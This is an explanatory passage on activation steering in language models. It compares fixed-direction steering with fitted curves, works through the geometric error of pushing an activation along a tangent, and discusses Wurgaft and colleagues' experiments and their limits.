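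A fixed direction is usually good enough for small changes. Suppose the values of a feature lie on a circle of radius 1 and we push an activation along the tangent. A push of length 0.1 ends 0.005 from the circle, a push of length 1 ends 0.41 away, and a push of length 3 ends 2.16 away. For small pushes, this distance is about half the square of the push's length.

A straight line is also enough when only the endpoint matters, as when someone wants to replace one answer with another. In the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, both paths from Monday to Thursday end at the same average for Thursday and differ only in between. The path matters for intermediate settings, such as a mean of 500 or a moderate degree of some trait.

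Many steering methods add a vector to an activation and let the user increase its strength until the behaviour changes. A large enough vector moves the activation far from those the model produced in training, so training has not shaped how the model responds to it. Steering may then produce unrelated tokens or change properties that the user did not mean to change.

A fitted curve doesn't solve this problem beyond its endpoints. The spline for ages runs from 10 to 100, and such splines are usually extended in a straight line, so steering towards an age of 150 would follow a straight line again past 100. Fitting the curve also requires examples with known intermediate values. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, which have no obvious equivalent of the days between Monday and Thursday.
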